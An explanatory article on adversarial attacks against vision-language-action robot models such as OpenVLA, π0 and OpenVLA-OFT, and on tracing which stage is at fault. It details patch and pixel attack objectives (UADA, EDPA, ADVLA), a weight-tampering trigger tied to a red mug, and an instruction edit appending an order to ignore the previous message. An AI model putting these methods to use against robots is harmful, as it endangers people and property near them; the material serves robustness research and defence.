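# Adversarial robustness of vision-language-action models: how much of the vulnerability comes from vision, language or the action head

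## What is a vision-language-action model, and how is one attacked?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction written in ordinary language and outputs movement commands for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

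Small, deliberate changes to the inputs of such a model can make the robot fail. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which the robot still completes its tasks despite these changes. Researchers have built a range of attacks that work, but it is harder to tell which part of the network the failure comes from: the part that processes the image, the language model in the middle, an optional reasoning step, or the part that produces the motor command. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes largely from simulated robots and appears largely in preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed.

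### One control step

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", a sample command from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). A camera takes a picture of the table. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters and a frequent target of attacks, receives the picture as one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It keeps no record of earlier images (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so its only inputs are the current image and the instruction.

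The vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that describes what is there. OpenVLA runs two encoders in parallel, SigLIP and DINOv2. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model uses both because SigLIP supplies information about what things are and DINOv2 supplies finer information about where they are. A small network called a projector then converts the resulting 256 vectors into the format the language backbone uses for words.

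The backbone here is Llama 2, an ordinary language model. It takes the image vectors and the instruction's tokens (words or pieces of words) as a single sequence and continues it as it would a sentence. Of the seven tokens it generates, three encode a change in the gripper's position, three encode a change in its orientation, and one opens or closes it. The arm makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

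Some models insert a reasoning stage before the action. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compare a model that has none with DeepThinkVLA, which first writes out a plan as text, and RD-VLA, which runs its internal vectors through the same block of the network twelve times and writes nothing. They express the pipeline as a composition of functions:

a = f_a(f_r(f_v(image), instruction))

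The vision encoder f_v processes the image, the reasoning module f_r combines the result with the instruction, and the action head f_a turns the output into the seven numbers a. Because each stage uses the previous stage's output, a disturbance in the image changes the input of every later stage, even if those stages work as intended. Each of them may shrink or enlarge the disturbance.

The formula has no separate term for the language backbone. The instruction enters at f_r, so f_r must cover both the backbone and the reasoning stage, or only the backbone if the model has no reasoning stage. A failure attributed to "the reasoning stage" based on this notation could therefore have occurred in the backbone.

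Real systems also differ from the scheme in ways that matter to an attacker. Many also take input from a wrist camera and the robot's joint positions, which an attacker who alters only the main camera's image leaves intact. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, uses one network twice. It first predicts a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement from the images, the robot's joint positions and that subtask (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). The second computation doesn't use the original instruction, so if the predicted subtask is wrong, the model computes the movement from the wrong subtask.

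Other embodied agents use a language model only as a planner. The model picks the next step or writes a short program, and a separate controller carries it out. SayCan and Code as Policies work this way, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the forerunners of VLA models. The stage-by-stage evidence on robustness concerns VLA models.

### From the backbone to the motors

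Action heads differ more from model to model than vision encoders do, and Li and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

OpenVLA uses discrete tokens. Its developers took the range of each of the seven command values in the training data, cut off the extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. Each bin got its own token, which replaced one of the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. On a scale from −1 to 1 a bin is about 0.008 wide, and two intended movements that land in the same bin come out identical. This costs some precision. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which compared several heads on one fixed backbone, found that a token head did much worse than a continuous one, and attributes the gap to lost detail in the timing and size of movements. (The tokens there came from a different scheme, called FAST.)

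A regression head outputs the numbers directly, without using the vocabulary. In OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' reworked version of OpenVLA, the regression head is a small network on top of the backbone. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the head's output and the movement in the demonstration.

Flow matching is the least intuitive of the three. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model called PaliGemma to an "action expert" of 300 million parameters. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain, the computation begins with random numbers in the shape of a movement command, A. Given the observation o, the network computes a direction v in which to shift them, and the program takes a small step that way:

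A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

After ten such steps, the noise has become a usable movement. The starting numbers are random, so the same image can lead to different movements on different runs, which helps when there are several good ways to grasp a tin. A regression head outputs a single movement, which may be an average of two good ones. In practice the difference can be small. In tests by Kim and colleagues, regression did about as well as diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching.

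OpenVLA outputs one movement per image. The newer models output an action chunk, a series of movements computed from a single observation. π0 produces 50 movements at a time, which take one second at its top rate of 50 commands per second. OpenVLA-OFT produces eight in the standard simulated tests, and the robot executes all eight before the model uses another image. Generating actions in parallel and in chunks raised OpenVLA's average success rate in those tests by about 14 percentage points. This could make the model more or less robust, since fewer images influence the episode but each one affects the arm's motion for longer.

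### Why an early error spreads

A robot's mistake affects its next input, unlike an image classifier's. If a disturbed image moves the gripper two centimetres to the left, the next image shows it there and the next command starts from that position, whether or not the attacker is still active. After a few steps, the arm may be in a position that is rare in the training data. Training only on polished demonstrations makes this worse because they contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice at recovering, a point Black and colleagues make in their paper on π0.

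The loop can also correct errors. In Kim and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed robot, π0 missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again. Another model, RDT-1B, missed the bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space. So the size of the error in one command only loosely predicts whether the task fails, and an attack that slightly changes the trajectory may have no effect or make the whole task fail, depending on when it happens.

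### Deliberate, random and natural disturbances

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". "Worst-case" matters because random noise of the same size usually has far less effect on a model's output.

A single unit in a neural network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs changes by ε with a random sign, the effects mostly cancel. For weights of similar size, the output then moves by something on the order of √n·ε·m, where m is the average size of a weight. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up and the output moves by n·ε·m. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388,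 so the attacker gets nearly 400 times the effect from changes of the same size.

A VLA model is not linear, so the figure is only an illustration, but Goodfellow and colleagues claim that deep networks behave linearly enough for the argument to apply. In their experiment, a network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on such images reduced that to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same size, as a control, left it at 86.2%. Similarly, for robots, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that an optimised sticker-like patch in the image made OpenVLA fail far more often than a patch of random noise did.

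Natural variation differs from an attack because nobody chooses it to do harm. Moving the camera, for example, changes almost every pixel, often by a lot. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests models on this kind of variation with 10,030 task variants. *LoopVLA* (2026) lists the benchmark's seven kinds of disturbance: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. A model can do well on all seven and still have no defence against an attacker, because ordinary variation is unlikely to produce the combination of pixel changes that does the most damage.

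### Budgets and gradient attacks

To compare attacks, researchers fix a budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to any single input value. For images, ε is usually 8/255. A digital image stores each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each value by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. If a pixel on the soup tin has red 180, green 40 and blue 35, the attacker may set red anywhere from 172 to 188, green from 32 to 48 and blue from 27 to 43. Most people would struggle to tell the extremes apart. The attack is strong because it changes all 50,176 pixels at once, in coordinated directions.

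The directions come from the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how much a harm score L would rise if that value went up slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The soup-tin pixel might end up at 188, 32, 43. FGSM takes little compute, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. Withstanding it is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust.

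Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Trinh and colleagues use ten steps, each a quarter of the budget (PGD-10), so at a budget of 8/255 each step shifts a value by 2/255. A value could reach its limit after four steps and then reverse if the gradient changes sign. Ten steps take about ten times the computation of FGSM, so they ran PGD on OpenVLA-OFT at only one budget.

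How close PGD comes to the true worst case has to be tested by experiment. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that it did nearly the same harm each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from small image classifiers, so it is an assumption that the conjecture also holds for robot models with billions of parameters.

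The harm score can also differ between attacks. An attacker can push a classifier away from its correct label, but for a robot the attacker has to choose another measure of harm. In *When Alignment Fails*, for instance, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) maximise the squared distance between the correct command and the command for the altered image. Trinh and colleagues needed a separate score for each type of model they attacked. "PGD-10 at 8/255" is therefore a standard budget and procedure, but it isn't quite the same attack on every model.

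Gaussian noise, which Trinh and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for sensor noise and poor light, is measured by its standard deviation σ and has no hard limit on how much each pixel can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their strongest setting of σ = 0.2 corresponds to 51 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, more than six times the largest change that the 8/255 budget allows. A model that withstands this noise can still fail under PGD because PGD's changes, though smaller, are chosen to cause errors.

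### Patches, words and access

In a patch attack, the attacker optimises one small region of the image and can change the pixels there by any amount. Yan and colleagues place patches either in the scene, where they imitate small objects, or on the robot's arm. One patch can stay in place for a whole episode and could in principle be printed, whereas an attack on every pixel normally requires someone to alter the image between the camera and the model at each step. Trinh and colleagues therefore use their pixel attacks to diagnose how small the model's safety margin is, and do not claim that the same disturbance would work in the physical world.

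Attacks on the instruction swap, add or remove words. For example, Yan and colleagues replace a named object with "the item", or append an order to ignore the previous message. ε limits changes to pixels, so it doesn't apply to these edits. Nobody has a way to equate a change of eight brightness steps per pixel with one changed noun, so any claim that vision is more vulnerable than language, or the reverse, depends on which two attacks are compared.

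Attacks also differ in what the attacker must have. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and can run PGD through the entire pipeline. A black-box attacker can observe only the model's outputs. A transfer attack falls between the two, because the attacker computes the disturbance on one model and applies it to another. The patch method in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* is also an intermediate case, since it requires only the vision encoder's parameters, according to Yan and colleagues. White-box attacks are the least realistic but reveal the most about a model's weaknesses. A transfer attack may fail because the target is robust or because the disturbance suited the original model better. Trinh and colleagues read their transfer results as a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could do.

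### LIBERO and the two measures

Most of the measurements come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. Studies of VLA models generally use four suites of ten tasks each. According to *LIBERO* (2023), the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate in the Spatial suite, but the layout varies. In the Object suite, it has to handle a different object in each task. In the Goal suite, the objects and layout stay fixed while the goal changes. The fourth suite, Long, contains longer tasks from a larger collection of 100.

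The basic measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, with no partial credit. On undisturbed LIBERO, Kim and colleagues report 76.5% for OpenVLA, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. *See What Matters* (2026) calls such scores "highly saturated", and they make it hard to tell good models apart.

Relative robustness is a model's success rate under disturbance divided by its success rate without disturbance. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.75% of episodes on LIBERO and, without further training, in 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. That is a loss of 16.7 percentage points and a relative robustness of 80.03 / 96.75, or about 83%. Two models can lose the same number of points but differ in relative robustness. If one falls from 90% to 60% and another from 60% to 30%, both lose 30 points, but the first keeps two thirds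 of its successes and the second keeps half.

Sample sizes vary between studies. Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes per suite, while Trinh and colleagues ran 50 for each combination of suite and random seed, for a total of 600 per model and attack. At a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points with 50 independent episodes and a little over one with 500. A five-point gap between two models on a single batch of 50 could therefore easily be due to chance.

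## What does it mean to trace vulnerability to one stage?

A drop in success rate shows that an attack works, but not where in the network things go wrong. The "source" of the vulnerability can also mean three different things. The entry point is where the disturbance enters the pipeline. The amplifier is a stage that makes the disturbance larger relative to the signal passing through that stage. The repair point is the stage that would restore the lost successes if engineers hardened or replaced it.

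An attack can enter at one point, be amplified at another and be easiest to repair at a third. In an invented example, an attacker enters through the camera image, shifting the pixels of a soup tin by a few brightness steps. The vision encoder's feature vectors move by only 2%, but the backbone amplifies this change enough to choose the tomato sauce beside the soup. The encoder might still be the easiest part to repair. If retraining cuts the shift in its features from 2% to 0.2%, the backbone no longer picks the wrong tin. An engineer could therefore reasonably trace the vulnerability to either the encoder or the backbone.

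Li and colleagues call the visual encoder "the primary interface through which adversarial image perturbations enter". This is close to true by definition, since an image has no other way in. They also write that the language backbone inherits the known weaknesses of language models, such as prompt injection. Neither statement establishes how much the effect of a given image attack grows in the encoder or the backbone.

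### The amplification ratio

Trinh and colleagues measure growth across the whole model with an amplification ratio:

ρ = ‖a_attacked − a_clean‖ / ε

The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation σ replaces ε. If noise with σ = 0.2 moves the command by a length of 0.4, then ρ = 2.

The numerator of this ratio is the length of a whole command, while the denominator is the typical change in a single pixel value, so the ratio doesn't show that the model doubles the disturbance. The whole noise image has 150,528 values, so its length is about 0.2 × √150,528, or 78. Dividing by that length instead gives a ratio of about 0.005, which would suggest that the model shrinks the disturbance nearly two-hundredfold. The ratio is useful for comparing models under the same disturbance, but a value above 1 has no special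 meaning.

The ratio also depends on the attack budget, ε. Commands have a limited range, so the action error levels off as ε grows. For DeepThinkVLA under FGSM, Trinh and colleagues' ratio falls from about 67 at ε = 2/255 to about 8 at ε = 32/255, even though the robot fails far more often at the larger budget.

### The Lipschitz bound

To relate the total to the stages, Trinh and colleagues use a standard inequality:

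‖change in action‖ ≤ L_action × L_reasoning × L_vision × ‖change in image‖

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that stage can magnify the difference between any two inputs. If L_vision is 4, two images that differ by 1 produce features that differ by at most 4.

The bound always holds, but it can be very loose, because the next stage may nearly remove the disturbance that one stage magnifies most. Suppose a disturbance has two components. The vision stage multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 0.5, and the reasoning stage multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. The constants are 4 and 3, so the bound allows a factor of 12. But the two stages together multiply the first component by 0.4 and the second by 1.5, so no disturbance can grow by more than a factor of 1.5. Real models show the same kind of gap. Trinh and colleagues calculate a ceiling of about 856 for OpenVLA-OFT's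 action head alone, against a measured ratio of 0.56 for the entire model. They leave the stages' separate contributions to future work.

### Why the factors don't give percentage shares

Even with exact constants, we couldn't say how much of the vulnerability comes from each stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vision stage multiplies every disturbance by 4, the reasoning stage by 5 and the action head by 0.5. A disturbance of 0.01 grows to 0.04, then to 0.2, and leaves the action head as an error of 0.1, for a total factor of 10.

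One way to assign shares is to set each stage's factor to 1 in turn and see how much of the error disappears.

| Stage with its factor set to 1 | Action error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | – |
| Vision | 0.025 | 75% |
| Reasoning | 0.020 | 80% |
| Action head | 0.200 | −100% (the error doubles) |

The reductions sum to 55%. If engineers instead halve each factor in turn, every stage "accounts for" 50% of the error, and the sum is 150%. Because the factors multiply, the effect of changing one stage depends on the other stages.

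Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and because the total factor is 10, the base-10 logarithms give shares of 60% for vision, 70% for reasoning and −30% for the action head. These sum to 100%, but they would change if a programmer multiplied all the encoder's outputs by 10 and divided the weights applied to them by 10. The robot would move exactly as before, yet the vision factor would now be 40 and the reasoning factor 0.5, with shares of 160% and −30%. The reasoning stage, previously the largest amplifier, would now shrink disturbances.

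For this reason, an amplifier is defined by the size of the disturbance relative to the signal. If the disturbance is 1% of the signal's length before a stage and 4% after it, the stage has amplified it fourfold. This solves the scaling problem, but the size of a disturbance still doesn't show how much harm it does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) corrupted instructions to π0.5 and to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments sampled from recorded LIBERO episodes. In GR00T, reversing a direction word such as "left" had some of the largest estimated effects on the action, while the overall pattern of internal activations changed comparatively little. They suspect that direction phrases lie close together in the model's internal space, so a small shift can change the meaning. They didn't clearly see this in π0.5. A stage could therefore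 pass on a small disturbance that has a large effect on the action, and measuring the disturbance's size would not reveal that effect.

### Injecting noise at one stage

Researchers trace failures in four main ways, each of which supports a different kind of claim. The simplest is to disturb the model at a chosen point and leave everything before it unchanged. For example, Trinh and colleagues add noise to the image, swap the object's name in DeepThinkVLA's written plan, or add noise to the finished motor command.

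Such a test measures downstream sensitivity, or how strongly later stages turn a disturbance at that point into a changed action. It can't show that an attacker altering the camera image could produce that disturbance inside the network. Noise added to the finished command bypasses the network for that step, so the result mostly reflects how much precision the task requires of the arm and how well the model recovers at later steps.

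*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison, between backbone layers in OpenVLA-OFT. It adds or subtracts 32 at a single internal value at the input to layer 0, 8, 16 or 24 and compares the resulting commands. Changes at the earlier layers caused the largest errors. Early layers may be fragile, or an early change may only have more layers in which to spread. A change of 32 may also be large relative to typical values in one layer and modest in another, so the same change doesn't necessarily disturb each layer equally.

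### Attacking one module alone

An attacker can also optimise the disturbance against a single module. To target the vision encoder, for example, the attacker searches for pixel changes that move the encoder's features as far as possible from their values on the unaltered image, and ignores the rest of the model.

If an attack designed only to change the vision encoder's features makes the robot fail, then an attacker needs only the encoder's weights. This matters in practice because many robot models reuse publicly available encoders. The failure doesn't show that the encoder amplified the attack, since the later stages still had to turn the altered features into a bad movement. If the robot succeeds, the result is weaker evidence, because the largest change in the features may lie in a direction that the backbone ignores. If an attack through the whole model at the same budget does much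 more damage, the encoder-only attack has missed weaknesses that depend on how the stages interact.

### The repair test

In a repair test, engineers harden or replace one part and measure how much of the lost success returns:

share recovered = (S_repaired − S_attacked) / (S_clean − S_attacked)

Say the clean success rate S_clean is 95% and an attack cuts it to 20%. If a hardened encoder brings it to 65%, the repair recovers 45 of 75 points, or 60%. A hardened backbone, tested separately, might bring it to 68% and so recover 64%. The two shares exceed 100% together because either repair may prevent the same failures. (These numbers are invented too.)

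The attacker has to recompute the attack for the repaired model. Otherwise, the apparent recovery may only show that the old attack no longer works on the new weights. The robot's success without an attack also has to be measured again, in case the repair made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks.

This is the most useful test for someone who wants to build a safer robot, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was in the repaired part. The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they traced which layers carried the information, then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the weights at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that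 to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so the researchers could overwrite a fact at almost any tested layer, including those far from where tracing had located it.

Later results are less stark. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, and they chose which layers to edit by direct measurement.

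Tracing did help in a robot study. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traced how MolmoBot's action expert receives information from the backbone, and found that the strongest influence came through layer 24 of 36. The researchers then cut all the other connections and briefly retrained the model. It averaged 44.5% success in simulation, close to the original's 46.9%, while a version that kept only layer 12 managed 17.8%. But the study didn't involve an attack, and finding the connection a robot needs for its normal work is a different task from finding the part that would stop an attack.

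### Restoring clean activations

These studies trace vulnerability using activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and saves its activations, the internal values the network computes. The researcher then runs the model on the disturbed input, but overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones, and the rest of the network computes the action from there. If the action returns to normal, restoring those activations was sufficient to undo the damage.

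The reverse experiment, which inserts disturbed activations into a clean run, tests whether clean activations at that place are necessary for correct behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither experiment's result implies the other's. Suppose a robot gets the tin's position by two internal routes, and an attack disturbs both. If one clean route is enough for a correct grasp, restoring either one recovers 100% of the success. If the grasp requires both to be clean, restoring only one recovers nothing. The recovered shares sum to 200% in the first case and 0% in the second, though the attack disturbed the same two routes.

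Late stages also tend to look important simply because an activation saved near the end of a clean run already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. For example, restoring the final command would always remove the whole error, but this wouldn't show that the command caused it.

In FlipVLA, Zhao and colleagues tampered with a few stored weights in the projector between OpenVLA-OFT's vision encoder and its backbone, so that the robot usually failed when a red mug was in view. Unlike the attacks on inputs described so far, this one alters the model itself. The attack suits tracing well because the original and tampered models can process exactly the same image.

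The restoration experiment used 500 inputs that contained the mug. The action error is the absolute difference between the two models' outputs, averaged over eight movements of seven values each. Zhao and colleagues restored activations in the backbone's first block, where each token position gathers information from other positions. A position's key determines how much weight the other positions give it, and its value is the content they receive.

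| Intervention | Action error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21760 | – |
| Restore the visual keys in the first block | 0.00255 | 98.8% |
| Restore the visual values in the first block | 0.10175 | 53.2% |
| After the first block, restore only the text positions | 0.00458 | 97.9% |
| After the first block, restore everything except the text positions | 0.21737 | 0.1% |
| After the first block, restore everything except the visual positions | 0.00288 | 98.7% |

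The reductions for keys and values sum to 152%, which is consistent with how attention multiplies content by its weight at each position. With clean keys, the distorted content apparently gets too little weight to do much harm. With clean values, the content is right but its weights are wrong, and about half the error remains. Because the two interact, no fixed percentage of the error can be assigned to the keys.

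After the first block, almost the whole effect is at the text positions. Altered text states alone reproduce 99.9% of the error, and restoring them removes nearly all of it, so the two directions of the test agree here. The instruction was never changed, though this result alone might suggest a failure of language. The mug was in the camera image, the tampering was in the projector, and the first block moved the effect to the text positions. The obvious repair is to restore the projector's original weights.

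Text positions seem to carry visual information in undisturbed models too. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* swapped activations between undisturbed runs in which the target object was in different places. In MolmoAct2, later text positions carried the target's location, and swapping as few as four of them at one layer retained 89% of the effect. In π0.5, image positions also carried the location, because they can receive information from the instruction in that model. The experiments covered only the first moment of an episode, with 13 pairs of objects. They show where information can be transferred, but don't rule out that it also exists elsewhere.

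FlipVLA's tracing has similar limits. It covers one model and one type of tampering, and it measures errors in single predictions instead of completed tasks. A pixel attack might work through different parts of the same network. Patching can also cover whole episodes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) overwrites activations at every step with those from another episode. But once the arm moves differently than it did in that other episode, the saved activations no longer match the scene in front of the camera.

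### Pixels, words and motor commands have no common unit

To rank entry points, researchers would need disturbances of equal size at each. Trinh and colleagues use pixel noise from σ = 0.01 to 0.2 and command noise from σ = 0.01 to 1.0. Equal values of σ are not equal disturbances, because σ = 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range for pixels but a twentieth of a command range from −1 to 1.

Expressing every budget as a percentage of the available range does little to make the budgets comparable. A 3% change to an image can involve 150,528 coordinated values, while a 3% change to a command to the arm involves seven at most. Words have no obvious range. Replacing "soup" with "sauce" changes a few letters and sends the arm to a different object, while a complete rewording may leave the task unchanged.

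Researchers could instead choose budgets that cause equal damage, but then every entry point would appear equally vulnerable by construction. They could also match budgets to what an attacker could realistically do, such as print one sticker or change one word. This is sensible for a security assessment, but the resulting ranking would depend on who has access to the camera feed or the instruction, as well as on the network.

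Action errors don't share a scale across models either. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another study of tampered weights, lists a baseline action size of 0.804 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.638 for π0 and 0.169 for discrete-token OpenVLA. An error of 0.1 is therefore about 12% of the baseline for OpenVLA-OFT and 59% for discrete-token OpenVLA. Success rates are easier to compare, as long as the tasks are the same and only one other thing varies, such as the model under a fixed image attack or one part of a model before and after a repair.

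## How much damage can altered images do, and is the vision encoder to blame?

In the simulated LIBERO tasks, a small pattern in the corner of the camera image can reduce OpenVLA's success rate from about three quarters of episodes to zero. Several attacks achieve this, and some need access only to the language backbone's table of word vectors, or no access to the backbone at all. The attacks alone don't establish that the vision encoder is the weak part, and when researchers hardened only the encoder, they recovered slightly less than half of the lost success.

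### Patches computed through the whole model

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacks OpenVLA with a patch that covers about 5% of the image. The attack is white-box and uses gradients from the action tokens back through the backbone and the encoder to the pixels.

Their main attack, UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack), tries to make each movement as wrong as possible. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins for a command value. UADA averages the bin values, weighted by these probabilities, and then changes the patch to bring that average closer to whichever end of the range is farther from the correct value:

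L = Σ_i (y_average,i − y_farthest,i)²

The sum runs over the command values under attack, and the attacker minimises L. If the correct sideways movement is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch pushes the average towards 1. An ordinary attack on a classifier only makes the correct bin unlikely, so the prediction could move to a neighbouring bin, which would change the movement by only about 0.007.

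The same paper has two other attack objectives. UPA (untargeted position-aware attack) turns the gripper's movement away from the correct direction. The other, a targeted attack, forces chosen command values to a fixed number, such as zero.

Wang and colleagues computed the patches on images from the Long suite and tested them on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on a different suite. Average success was 76.5% without a patch and 71.7% with a patch of random noise. It fell to 10.3% under UPA and to 0% under UADA on the three position values. The ordinary classifier attack also reduced success to less than 1%, so UADA's more elaborate objective made little difference to task success. UADA did cause larger movement errors along the first axis, at 21.0% of the largest possible error against 14.1% under the classifier attack. But errors of either size, repeated at every step, were enough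 to make nearly every episode fail.

The damage from the targeted attack depends heavily on the task. Forcing movement along the first axis to zero left a success rate of 0.5%, while forcing one of the rotations to zero left 32.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the arm can often complete tasks without that rotation.

They also ran 100 trials with a real arm, where the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. This is well below the simulated result, but the patch worked on the physical robot without further adaptation.

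The gradient passes through every stage, so such a patch can exploit a weakness in any of them. To learn more about the encoder, researchers have to leave the later stages out of the calculation.

### Attacks that use only the encoder's output

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes an attack called EDPA (embedding disruption patch attack) that does not use the robot's actions. The attacker needs the vision encoder, the projector that converts its output for the backbone, and the vectors that represent the words of the instruction. In OpenVLA, those word vectors come from the backbone's vocabulary table, but the attack uses none of the layers that process them.

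Let p_i be the projected feature vector for region i of the clean image, and p′_i the vector for the same region once the patch is in the image. Let w_j be the vector for token j of the instruction. With N regions and M tokens, the attacker looks for the patch δ that maximises the following score, averaged over many images:

α · L_patch + (1 − α) · L_align

L_patch = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(p_i, p′_k)/τ) ]

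L_align = (1/(N·M)) Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) |

The cosine (cos) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In L_patch, the fraction is close to 1 if the clean vector for a region resembles the attacked vector for the same region much more than it resembles the attacked vectors for other regions. The logarithm and the loss are then close to zero. If the clean vector no longer resembles the attacked vector for its own region, the fraction shrinks and the loss grows. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

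Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has two regions, a soup tin and another part of the table, and that τ is 0.1. Before the attack, the tin region has a similarity of 0.9 with itself and 0.1 with the other region, which gives a loss of about 0.0003. If the patch changes these to 0.2 and 0.4, the loss rises to about 2.1, because the encoder's original output for the tin is now more similar to its patched output for the other region than to its patched output for the tin.

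L_align measures how much the patch changes the match between image regions and words. If the similarity between the tin's region and the word "soup" falls from 0.30 to 0.10, that pair contributes 0.20 to the average. The main experiments used a weight of α = 0.8, so L_patch counted for most of the score. For OpenVLA, the patches worked at every value of α the researchers tried, including α = 1, which removes the words from the score. The attack therefore doesn't depend on breaking the link between image and instruction.

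A single adversarial patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which had to work across all the images, reduced OpenVLA's average success rate from 74.7% to 0%. With a patch of random noise, the success rate was 53.3%.

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead spread their changes over the whole image, altering each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount. They used PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features after the projector, without using the instruction. They describe this as an attack in feature space, but the attacker changes only pixels and uses the features to score the changes. Their method computes a new disturbance for every camera frame.

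OpenVLA's success rate was 76.5% on clean images and 60.9% under an attack with a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, it fell to 9.3% after four PGD steps and 0% after six. With random noise at 8/255, the success rate was 76.1%. A sparse attack that changed only the 10% of image regions with the most encoder attention also reduced success to 0% at 4/255.

Recomputing the disturbance for every frame requires a fast computer. Each PGD step took about 0.06 seconds on a high-end graphics card (an NVIDIA H100), so six steps take about 0.36 seconds. OpenVLA issues a command roughly every 0.17 seconds, so a six-step attack at this speed would be too slow for a real robot, although a simulator can pause until each disturbance is ready.

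The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites, calculated as 100% minus the published failure rate.

| Attack | Access needed | Model | Clean success | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA patch | Whole model | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% |
| UPA patch | Whole model | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 10.3% |
| EDPA patch | Encoder, projector, word vectors | OpenVLA | 74.7% | 0% |
| EDPA patch | Encoder, projector, word vectors | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 35.2% |
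| EDPA patch | Encoder, projector, word vectors | π0 | 85.4% | 53.9% |
| ADVLA, 4/255, six steps | Encoder, projector | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% |

Several attacks reduce OpenVLA's success rate to zero or close to it, so its results are little help in comparing the attacks' strength. The other two models kept some of their success under EDPA, with relative robustness of 36% for OpenVLA-OFT and 63% for π0. Both use a wrist camera as well as the main one, and the researchers put a separate patch in each view. The researchers suggest that the extra view helps, and that π0 benefits from having seen wrist images since its initial robot training. But the models also differ in backbone and action head (π0 uses flow matching), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoder or the cameras.

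### Patches that transfer between models

Both UADA and EDPA produced patches that look like parts of a robot arm, although neither objective refers to an arm. EDPA's developers suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance, because the arm is in every training image from the main camera. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a VLA model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that passes for the arm would make the model plan from the wrong starting point.

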